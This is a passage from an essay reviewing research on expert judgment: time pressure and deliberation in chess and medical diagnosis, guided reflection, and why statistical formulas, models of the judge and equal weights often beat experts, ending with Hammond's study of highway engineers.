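They also concluded that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own data. On the grandmasters' scale, the moves averaged 2.32 after 15 seconds and 2.93 after the players had thought longer. The gain was about twice that in the earlier experiment. In tactical positions, the average rose from 2.22 to 3.11. The moves also improved by Stockfish's evaluation.

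The online format may have exaggerated the gap. Some players complained that they had too little time to calculate and type in their moves. The researchers told players not to use a computer but could not watch them during the four minutes. Even so, all three experiments suggest that players below master level choose better moves when they have a few minutes to think.

*When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports a similar effect of skill outside chess, in one experiment on basketball and another in which people judged whether designer handbags were genuine. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard to break into parts, and such tasks offer less to analyze than a tactical chess problem does.

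### Doctors are often faster when they are right

In medicine, many of the best-known results come from studies that recorded how long doctors took but didn't control it. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) had 75 new Canadian medical graduates diagnose 25 written cases. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, so faster diagnoses were more often correct.

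Sherbino and colleagues also found the correlation between time and errors within 23 of the 25 cases. Every graduate was diagnosing the same patient in each case, so the correlation probably doesn't arise just because hard cases take longer and produce more errors. It also remained after the researchers adjusted for the graduates' licensing exam scores.

These checks do not settle the question, because the same case can be easy for one doctor and hard for another. In 19 of the 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate. Suppose one doctor has seen five patients with a rare infection and another has only read about it. The experienced doctor recognises the infection immediately. Her colleague spends two minutes on the case and gets it wrong, but would not have done better by answering faster.

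In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave eight cases to 117 residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. The residents averaged 115 seconds on correct diagnoses and 129 seconds on wrong ones. The study compared each resident's times with their own, so the gap can't be due to good diagnosticians being faster in general.

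Staal and colleagues call their study a randomised experiment, but they randomised which cases the residents saw beforehand, not how much time they took. They hoped the earlier cases would mislead the residents into diagnosing the same diseases again. The attempt failed, and the residents worked through the later cases at their own pace.

Staal and colleagues doubt that difficult cases fully explain the 14-second gap, because the residents judged their own accuracy poorly. A resident's average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. But this figure compares residents with one another. Individual residents were about 12 points less confident (out of 100) in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, and found the cases they got wrong more complex. This suggests that they took longer and made more mistakes on cases they found hard.

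The link between speed and accuracy doesn't always appear. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, residents read cases with a suggested diagnosis. They took longer when the suggestion was wrong, but their times didn't differ significantly between the cases they got right and those they got wrong.

In *Blink or Think*, Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2014) analysed the keystrokes of 500 medical residents taking an American certification exam. On 80 diagnosis questions, the residents changed an average of 12% of their initial answers, or about ten each. They were almost twice as likely to change a wrong answer to a right one as a right answer to a wrong one. The average resident therefore gained at most about three correct answers out of 80, and fewer if some changes were from one wrong answer to another. The residents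 chose which answers to change, so the benefit might not extend to answers they felt no need to reconsider.

### Telling doctors to slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 cases to 204 residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and got 45.0% of them right, while the quick group spent 69 seconds and got 44.5% right.

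The researchers gave the instructions to different year groups rather than randomising them. If the 2011 group was slightly weaker, that could have hidden a benefit from slowing down. With 20 cases per resident, the study could also have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points. The quick group still spent more than a minute on each case, which is long enough to do some analysis. The result is good evidence that 20 extra seconds bring no large benefit, but it doesn't show how residents would do with only 20 seconds per case, or with up to 20 minutes.

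A few experiments have controlled the available time more directly. In one, 42 American residents diagnosed difficult written cases, some under a generous time limit and some under a short one. The researchers randomly assigned the residents to versions of the test that set different limits for the same case. The residents diagnosed 47.2% correctly under the generous limit and 39.4% under the short one. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), but it is some of the most direct evidence that too little time makes doctors less accurate.

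The same researchers also warned some residents that their time would be restricted. The warning made no significant difference to their accuracy, although it lowered their confidence. In two earlier experiments by AlQahtani and colleagues, residents who kept hearing that they were behind schedule did become less accurate. They heard this no matter how fast they worked, so anxiety may have caused some of the errors.

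Harder cases may help explain why the time limit had an effect when Norman's instructions did not. The researchers who imposed the limit picked cases that residents would find hard to recognise, while Norman's team included easier ones. A doctor may run out of time if she has to work out the answer, but a limit makes no difference when she recognises the disease in ten seconds.

### Diagnosis at a glance

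Doctors can take in an image much faster than a written case. In *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) showed doctors chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The doctors saw each image for between 175 milliseconds and one second and were asked whether it was normal. They correctly identified 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal electrocardiograms.

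In a second experiment, the team gave doctors between one and 20 seconds and also asked them for a diagnosis. Their accuracy was about 74% for both kinds of image. Residents wrongly called 27% of the normal electrocardiograms abnormal, compared with 10% for fully trained physicians. Monteiro and colleagues argue that such results cast doubt on whether fast thinking causes errors and whether slowing doctors down would prevent them.

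*Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* did find that a longer look helps. In the experiment, 16 radiologists and 18 medical students had either 200 or 500 milliseconds to look at an X-ray. At 200 milliseconds, the radiologists did far better than chance, while the students were guessing. Accuracy was higher at 500 milliseconds. Even when a glance is enough to notice that a scan is abnormal, the radiologist still has to find out what is wrong.

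### Rushing and slowing down

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that people did worse on reasoning puzzles when their deliberation was limited. They also compared people encouraged to think slowly with people given no special instructions. Slowing down improved performance only slightly, if at all, and by less than rushing had reduced it.

We would expect this asymmetry if extra time has diminishing returns and people already choose a sensible pace. Suppose a doctor gets 35% of difficult cases right after 30 seconds, 45% after 90 seconds and 46% after three minutes. If she normally takes 90 seconds, cutting her time to 30 seconds lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points, while doubling it raises her accuracy by only one. An experiment that compared only 30 seconds with three minutes would show an 11-point advantage for slow thinking, but ten of those points would come from letting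 her work at her normal pace.

The medical experiments fit this account, although they used different cases and doctors. To find out when extra time stops helping, researchers would need to test many time limits in a single experiment, from a few seconds to much longer than doctors normally take.

### Guided reflection

Some researchers have given doctors a procedure to follow instead of just asking them to be careful. The best-studied is guided reflection, also called deliberate reflection, which Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia. She goes back to the case and writes down the findings that support pneumonia, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing, such as a fever. She then lists other possible diagnoses, such as a blood clot in the lung, and checks each in the same way before deciding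 whether to change her mind.

In a 2019 meta-analysis of reflective strategies, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth estimated that guided reflection improves diagnostic accuracy by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor who used it would do better than about 65% of doctors who didn't. A 2022 review led by Justine Staal covered a wider range of reasoning tools meant for the workplace, including checklists, and found a small average improvement.

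In one trial, however, a directed search for other diagnoses made no overall difference to accuracy. Ilgen and colleagues (2013) asked medical students, residents and senior doctors either to carry out this search or to trust their sense of familiarity. The search resembled guided reflection but did not require them to look for findings that supported the alternatives, which may be why it did not help.

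Experimental conditions may also make guided reflection look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Researchers often choose misleading cases and require doctors to reflect on every one, with the full case description available. A doctor on a ward has to decide when to reflect, and often has no complete written case to go back to. In two studies that reported large improvements, the doctors also received new clinical information before their second answer.

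### Why a procedure can succeed where slowing down fails

A doctor told only to be careful has more time but no instructions for using it. She may reread the case and collect more evidence for the diagnosis she already has in mind.

Chess players do something similar. *Inflexibility of experts* (2008) describes chess problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Experts who saw the familiar solution often missed the better one. A control group of experts found it when the researchers changed the position to remove the familiar solution. The players were skilled enough to find the better solution, but their first idea seems to have kept their attention on the parts of the board relevant to it. More time would help such players only if they stopped following that idea.

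In guided reflection, a doctor looks for evidence against her first diagnosis and considers alternatives. Mamede and colleagues (2010) tested whether this corrects misleading first impressions. Residents worked through some cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which resembled the earlier cases but were different diseases. The residents tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis, an error known as availability bias. They became more accurate when they returned to these cases and used guided reflection.

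Teaching doctors about biases in general seems to help less than giving them a list of possible diagnoses. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) compared two checklists. One reminded people of flaws in their thinking, with questions such as whether they had considered the weaknesses of heuristics. The other listed possible diagnoses for the patient's symptoms. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. A doctor who knows she might be biased still has to think of the right disease, and the list can supply it.

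### Knowledge limits both fast and slow judgment

Reflection can only help doctors use what they already know. Mamede and colleagues compared immediate diagnoses with those made after careful conscious analysis. The analysis helped residents on complex cases but not on simple ones, which they could already solve. It helped medical students only on simple cases, probably because they did not know enough medicine to solve the complex ones however long they thought.

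Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, treat knowledge as central to diagnostic skill. In their account, doctors quickly retrieve possible diagnoses, mostly from experience, and slowly test them with formal knowledge. A doctor who has never seen or read about a disease can't diagnose it by either recognition or analysis. Lawson, Larrick and Soll similarly found that slow thinking on reasoning problems worked best for people who knew the rule the problem required.

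Lack of knowledge also makes errors harder to notice. When 47 Canadian medical residents could reconsider 16 quick diagnoses, they changed only 8% of them, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The diagnoses they changed had originally scored about half as much as the ones they kept, so they had some idea of where they had gone wrong, but they left most of their errors unchanged.

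This is a problem for the common advice to slow down only when necessary, since doctors who are wrong often don't see the need. Guided reflection for every patient would take too long in a busy hospital and would add little in simple cases. A hospital could instead require it for symptoms that its doctors often misdiagnose, so that they would use it even when they felt sure.

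## Why do simple formulas predict better than experts?

In guided reflection, the doctor still weighs what she has written down and chooses a diagnosis. A hospital or a bank can instead use a formula for that last step. Paul Meehl's 1954 review, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared these mechanical predictions with clinical ones, in which a person combines the facts in her head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues.

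The oldest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners seeking parole, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man a point for every favourable fact. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Prison psychiatrists did about as well as the points at identifying men who would keep their parole, but worse overall at identifying those who would break it. They also left many cases undecided, while the points gave a prediction for every man.

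In a 1943 study, Theodore Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and a formula predicted the grades of new students. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the study in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

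### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%.

In one such count, from Grove and Meehl's article, the formula won in 64 of the 136 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were about even. A win required a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. When the two tie, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

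The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and colleagues could not use them to identify where experts have an advantage. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas. The team also found that experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which many clinicians regard as their best source.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and her colleagues reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that of the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favoured the clinicians.

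*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
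| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Some of the formula's advantage may be due to chance, because weights that fit one group of applicants well will fit the next group less well. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict either one better than the formula.

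Formulas have done less well in medical diagnosis. Few studies have directly compared published diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgment, and in those the rules were rarely better. Often one method misses fewer sick patients and the other raises fewer false alarms, so the better choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

### The experts were not in a hurry

Neither Meehl's review nor the later studies are evidence against fast judgment in particular. Sarbin's counsellors interviewed every student, and many clinicians could hold a case conference before deciding. Once built, a formula is usually faster than the experts, since a clerk can add up 21 points in a minute.

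Experts seem to be bad at combining information. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at putting it together. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors rated individual features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined their ratings of the individual features did predict survival.

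Combining different measures into one judgment is hard. Dawes imagines an admissions officer comparing an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. To weigh test scores against grades, she needs to know how widely each varies among applicants and how well each predicts success. Most people who make such decisions know neither, and they can't find out by thinking longer.

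### A formula made from the expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula containing only what experts already knew could improve on their judgments. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. From the 11 scores in each profile, the psychologists rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

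For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing that person's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. This formula, called a model of the judge, imitates one person's usual way of weighing the evidence. Goldberg then compared both with the actual diagnoses, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When he built the models from one-seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79% were still more accurate.

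A formula that copies the psychologist's ratings can predict more accurately than she does because it keeps her average policy and removes the noise that tiredness or distraction adds. Kahneman and Klein consider this the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

The improvement was small, however. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The best possible weights for these patients would have reached 0.46. Goldberg's psychologists lost more accuracy by using the wrong weights than by being inconsistent.

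Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of such models, Robert Libby's study of loan officers. Libby gave 43 officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% correctly, and models of their judgments classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later noticed that a few extreme values distorted many of the ratios. When he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of them were more accurate than the officers they modeled. A bank could easily make Libby's mistake, so even a simple formula needs someone who knows how to prepare the data.

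### The lens model equation

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the reasons why a judge may be inaccurate. It treats the cues as a lens through which the judge tries to see the outcome. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's answers from the same cues. They can then split the judge's accuracy into parts:

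accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. The other terms are also correlations:

- G is knowledge. It measures how closely the predictions of the judge's formula match those of the best formula.
- Rₑ is predictability, or how well the best formula predicts the outcome.
- Rₛ is consistency, or how closely the judge follows her own formula.
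- C measures any insight that the formulas miss. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from her formula in the right direction.

Suppose a loan officer's knowledge is 0.9, predictability is 0.8 and her consistency is 0.7. If C is zero, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. A model of her judgment keeps knowledge at 0.9 but raises consistency to 1, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. The best formula would reach 0.80. Most of her shortfall comes from inconsistency, which she could remove without learning anything new about lending.

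The model also discards any insight of hers that C measures. She would need a C of about 0.5 to do as well as her model, so her departures from her own rule would have to be very well judged.

Such insight seems to be rare. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average C was 0.05, although it was 0.17 in tasks with expert judges. People's average accuracy was 0.55, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of their judgment. The 0.64 is probably a little too high, because it comes from the same cases used to build the models.

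Goldberg's psychologists had some insight too. For the typical psychologist, knowledge was 0.68, predictability 0.46, consistency 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part of the equation is then 0.24 and the second about 0.05, and their sum is close to the observed accuracy of 0.28. Perfect consistency would have raised the first part by 0.07. The model gained that 0.07 but lost the 0.05 that came from insight, so it was only slightly more accurate than the typical psychologist.

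Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing people with models helped most when the outcome was predictable, the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and researchers supplied the values of the cues instead of leaving judges to work them out. Expert judges applied their policies more consistently than novices but did not weight the cues more accurately.

One reason may be that it is hard to learn from outcomes how much weight to give each cue. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved more when they were told how the cues were related to the outcome, but found no evidence that learning the outcomes alone helped. When a loan to a firm with high debts goes bad, the loan officer learns that the firm failed, but not how much weight to give debt in the next case.

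### Equal weights

A formula can work well even if nobody has calculated the best weights. Dawes studied formulas that give every cue the same weight. He used psychology students' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how highly the faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate them.

The predictions with equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 when the weights were fitted to half of the students and tested on the others. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from just 23 of the 111 students.

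To use equal weights, a bank first has to put its ratings on a common scale. It subtracts the average from each rating and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings usually vary. Suppose it rates firms out of ten on three factors:

| Factor | Average | Standard deviation | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 6 | 2 | 8 → +1 | 6 → 0 |
| Credit history | 7 | 1 | 6 → −1 | 9 → +2 |
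| Management | 5 | 2 | 7 → +1 | 4 → −0.5 |
| Total | | | 21 → +1 | 19 → +1.5 |

Firm A has more raw points, but firm B scores higher on the common scale. Credit history varies least, so a one-point difference there counts for more. Grove and Meehl note that simple sums of raw scores tend to do worse than properly weighted formulas, and unequal scales are one likely reason.

If cash flow deserves twice the weight of each of the other two factors, firm A would score 2 and firm B 1.5, so their order would change. But over many firms, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94 if the three ratings are unrelated, and higher if the ratings tend to rise and fall together. The choice of weights can therefore decide a close case but has little effect on overall accuracy, as long as every cue is weighted in the right direction.

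Fitted weights, however, are affected by chance patterns in the data. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 past cases for each cue before expecting fitted weights to beat equal weights. A bank with 40 past loans and ten cues has only four cases per cue, so it would do better to add up the ratings with equal weights.

One of Dawes's formulas for marital happiness subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. In a study of 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

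### Broken legs and unique people

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. In his example, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because he nearly always does, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people can notice such facts, but replied that someone should count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose a loan officer reverses the formula's yes-or-no prediction on 20 out of 200 loans. If she is right about eight, the formula would have been right about the other 12, so she has made four fewer correct predictions than the formula would have. If she is right about 15, the bank should let her continue and try to find out what she is noticing.

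The studies provide some evidence that experts too often see a fact as decisive enough to overrule the formula. Experts had extra information in most of the 136 studies Grove reviewed and still rarely beat the formula. This evidence is limited because decisive facts are uncommon, so even an expert who used them perfectly would hardly change an average over hundreds of cases. An organisation could reasonably let experts overrule a formula for a short list of clear reasons, such as fraud or a factory fire, and record the results.

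Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while doctors and parole boards deal with individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that a particular delinquent is certain either to offend again or not to, whatever happens to 80% of people like him. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. He will either live or die, but he would be foolish to treat the choice as unimportant.

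Formulas can also use an experienced clinician's subtle impressions if she records them as ratings, although critics say they can't. In a 1941 study, Phyllis Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' judgments, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. She chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who recovered fully and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49%. The staff supplied much of the information the scale used, so the study supports using experts as observers.

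### Recht's account of the contest

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because Meehl's rules for comparing them with experts favor formulas. Under these rules, the question must have only a few possible answers, the information must be machine-readable, and the researcher must judge predictions by their average score.

Consider all the firms whose files look the same to the bank. If a fraction q of them repay and the bank gives each a probability p of repaying, its average Brier score, in the version that counts only one of the two outcomes, is

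q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part of the result depends on the forecast. It is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so the best forecast is the repayment rate for such firms. If 70% repay, a forecast of 70% for every firm scores 0.21. An officer who wavers between 50% and 90% for no good reason scores 0.25.

This shows why the ideal forecast is statistical, but a real formula must estimate the rate from past cases, and the estimate may be poor if there are few cases or the world has changed. The argument also doesn't explain why a model of the judge would beat the judge, since such a model uses no past outcomes. The evidence from Goldberg and Einhorn is still needed to show that people combine information poorly.

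Recht's conditions help show where the results apply. A formula is suited to predicting whether a prisoner will break parole, but not to deciding how to help him rebuild his life, because nobody can list the possible answers to that question in advance. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for such open-ended problems. Scoring methods by their average performance also leaves out considerations that may matter to a judge or a doctor, such as mercy or a patient's wishes.

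Recht also warns that formulas go out of date. Some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about hiring, where they found no evidence that changes in jobs had made formulas worse than experts, and they note that the main aspects of a manager's job have changed little in decades. Both views can be right, so an organisation has to keep recording outcomes to check whether its own formula still works.

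### Questions with no past outcomes

Goldberg intended his method for cases where there are no known outcomes to fit a formula to. Suppose a bank starts lending to a new industry and won't know for ten years which loans were good. It can't calculate the best weights, but its officers can choose the factors that probably matter, decide whether a high or low value of each is favourable, and rate each firm on each factor. A clerk can then add up the standardised ratings. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts can also set the weights themselves, preferably by averaging several people's opinions.

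If the officers have already judged a few hundred firms, the bank could build a model of their judgments instead. It would have no outcomes to show which officer was most accurate. In Goldberg's study of 29 psychologists, neither consistency nor agreement with colleagues reliably identified the most accurate one. The average of all 29 psychologists' judgments had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a single psychologist. Modelling that average brought no further gain because averaging had already removed most of the noise. However, averaging required every psychologist to read every profile.

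None of these methods can correct a mistake that all the experts share. If the officers wrongly believe that family firms are safe, a formula built from their opinions will favour family firms every time. In the lens model equation, a perfectly consistent formula with knowledge of 0.1 and predictability of 0.8 has an accuracy of only 0.08. Until outcomes are known, the bank has to rely on other evidence that its factors matter, such as research on similar industries.

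Equal weights and models of the judge also require many comparable cases. A bank can standardise its ratings of 40 firms and rank them. But if it wants to predict the year a new technology will make the whole industry obsolete, it has only one case, so it can't calculate a standard deviation or rank anything.

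## When does analysis make a judgment worse?

In studies in Meehl's tradition, researchers built most of the formulas that beat experts, and they had time to check their work. An expert who analyses a case alone has to find her own method, and she may choose the wrong one or misapply it. The best evidence on how often this matters comes from the highway study that Hammond and colleagues reported in 1984 and published in an engineering journal in 1987. Each of 21 engineers judged the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of the same 40 Colorado roads. They made each judgment in three ways, using film strips, bar graphs and formulas they wrote themselves.

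### Errors of the eye and errors of the intellect

The study grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik, who also originated the lens model. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) contrasted two ways of finding the size of a distant object. A physicist measures the object's distance and apparent size, then calculates its actual size from a known law. Someone who just looks at the object has no time to measure and no law to apply, so she relies on many cues that are each only roughly related to distance. Brunswik called the physicist's method "certainty-geared" and perception "uncertainty-geared".

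Calculating and judging by eye produce different kinds of error, as Sundh and colleagues found with areas. A person who judges a 20-metre tree by eye might say 17 metres or 24, but is unlikely to be off by much more, because no single misleading cue outweighs all the others. A physicist who calculates the height from the tree's distance will usually say 20, but will say 200 if he misplaces a decimal point in that distance.

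People can also do something like statistics by eye, without a formula. Brunswik describes a 1939 experiment by Hofstätter in which about 30 people compared bundles of sticks and could judge how much the lengths in a bundle varied relative to their average. Children aged eight to ten did well, and experienced statisticians had the same illusions as everyone else.

Brunswik speculated that failures of the intellect threatened survival more than failures of perception did. Hammond and colleagues set out to measure how often analysis fails when experts do it themselves.

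### Which tasks call for which kind of thinking

Hammond developed Brunswik's contrast into cognitive continuum theory, which places ways of thinking on a range from intuition through common sense to analysis. Tasks lie on a matching range, and their features can encourage either intuition or analysis. According to the theory, people are most accurate when their thinking matches the task.

| Feature of the task | Encourages intuition | Encourages analysis |
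|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| Display | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement | By eye | With instruments |
| Overlap between cues | High | Low |
| Rule for combining the cues | None known | Known |
| Best weights | Roughly equal | Unequal |

A person who sees many overlapping cues at once, and knows no rule for combining them, tends to form a rough average. This usually works well even if she gives some cues the wrong weight, much as Dawes's equal weights did, but it works badly when the right answer depends on an exact rule. *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research in Judgment and Decision* (Hammond, 1986) suggested that intuition might outperform analysis where the available models are weak or experts disagree about which model is right.

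Many people seem to hold a similar theory. In *People’s Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, Inbar, Cone and Gilovich asked students how far each of 25 choices should depend on intuition or reason. The students leaned towards intuition for choosing a dessert and towards reason for deciding where to put a toxic waste dump. The more objectively other people thought a choice's outcome could be assessed, the more the students favoured reason (a correlation of 0.89). The experiment did not test whether acting on these beliefs makes people more accurate.

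### Forty roads judged in three ways

The engineers first watched film strips, with about 100 pictures of each stretch of road, and rated the roads from 1 to 10. At least a week later, they judged the same roads from bar graphs of eight to ten cues, such as lane width and the number of intersections per mile. In the last stage, they had only the names of the cues, a calculator, pencils and paper. For each of the three qualities, they wrote a formula that would work for any two-lane rural road.

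Hammond's team chose the qualities to suit different kinds of thinking. Engineers have no rule for calculating a road's beauty, so judging it called for intuition. They regularly calculate capacity from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, so that judgment called for analysis. Safety fell in between, because engineers broadly agree on what makes a road dangerous but have no standard formula.

The team measured accuracy by the correlation between an engineer's answers and the correct ones. The correct answers came from 91 citizens' ratings for beauty, seven years of accident records for safety, and the manual for capacity. The team therefore scored the capacity answers against a model rather than real traffic, and an engineer who remembered the manual's procedure could have scored perfectly. One engineer recalled that the procedure multiplied a maximum capacity by several factors, but he had forgotten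 the exact process and most of the numbers.

### Formulas did best, but not for everyone

Accuracy tended to rise from film strips to bar graphs to formulas for all three qualities, most clearly for beauty. Even so, many engineers were more accurate with at least one of the two displays, film strips or bar graphs, than with their own formula. The table shows how many, and its third column gives this number after a statistical correction for slips in the formulas and inconsistency in the other judgments.

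| Quality | Better by film strip or graph | Same count after correction | Expected if all methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | About 13 |
| Safety | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 14 |
| Beauty | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 14 |

The last column is needed because each engineer had two chances to beat his formula. If all three methods were equally accurate, at least one of the displays would beat the formula two times in three by luck alone. Hammond and colleagues concluded that intuition and common sense frequently outperform analysis, but 11 out of 21 is slightly fewer than equally accurate methods would produce, so the counts for capacity and safety slightly favor the formulas. Still, about half of the engineers would have judged capacity better by some other means, which shows that an expert's own analysis does not set an upper limit on his accuracy.

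The result for beauty was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Engineers had never tried to calculate beauty before, and 15 of the 21 could only think to add up weighted cues. This happened to suit the task because the citizens' ratings also followed a weighted sum almost exactly, and the cues overlapped so much that the wrong weights did little harm.

When the engineers judged beauty by eye, they seem to have combined the cues in much the same way as the formula, but less consistently, because the formula treated every road alike. Once the researchers corrected for inconsistency, the formulas lost their advantage, and 14 engineers did better with a film strip or graph, exactly the number expected by chance. The formulas also relied on human perception for their inputs, because 14 of the citizens had watched the film strips and rated the cues.

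### An extra minus sign

The formulas produced both the best and the worst performances on the capacity task. One engineer meant to subtract several amounts from a maximum of 2,500 vehicles an hour, but he wrote an extra minus sign, so features that should have lowered his estimates raised them. His answers correlated at −0.57 with the correct ones. When the researchers corrected the sign and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to 0.88, and he went from the worst engineer on the task to the best.

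Another engineer started by giving each of the ten safety cues a weight of 0.10. He raised the weights of the important cues to 0.12 and meant to lower some others to 0.08, but he wrote 0.8. As a result, the cues he cared about least counted nearly seven times as much as the ones he cared about most. His answers had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accident rates, and his average error was 44 on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32.

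The researchers found mistakes in 24 of the roughly 60 formulas. The mistakes hardly mattered for beauty, where the typical faulty formula's answers had a correlation of 0.997 with the corrected formula's. The figure was 0.72 for safety and 0.67 for capacity. Most of the beauty formulas, but few of the others, were simple sums, in which a mistake in one weight may have little effect on the answer. The two engineers would probably have caught their mistakes by trying their formulas on a familiar road.

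Slips do not fully explain why some engineers did better without a formula, since correcting for them slightly raises the number who did so on capacity and safety. But the correction also removes the inconsistency from judgments made by eye or from graphs, so it makes those methods look more precise than they are for anyone in practice.

### Did it help to match thinking to the task?

To test the theory's main claim, the team scored how analytically each engineer thought in each of the nine combinations of quality and method. An engineer's score rose if his answers followed a consistent rule, if that rule was complicated, if he made many tiny errors and a few large ones, and if he trusted his method more than his answers. For 19 of the 21 engineers, thinking became more analytical as the task did, and the average correlation was 0.51.

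Engineers were less accurate when their thinking matched the task less closely, with an average correlation of about −0.35 between mismatch and accuracy. (The report gives −0.37, which is on the transformed scale the team used for averaging.) This is the study's strongest support for the theory, but some of the correlation may come from how the team scored thinking. For the formulas, the researchers measured consistency by comparing what an engineer wrote with what he had intended. A stray minus sign therefore made his thinking count as less analytical, and so as a worse match for an analytical task, while also making his answers much less accurate.

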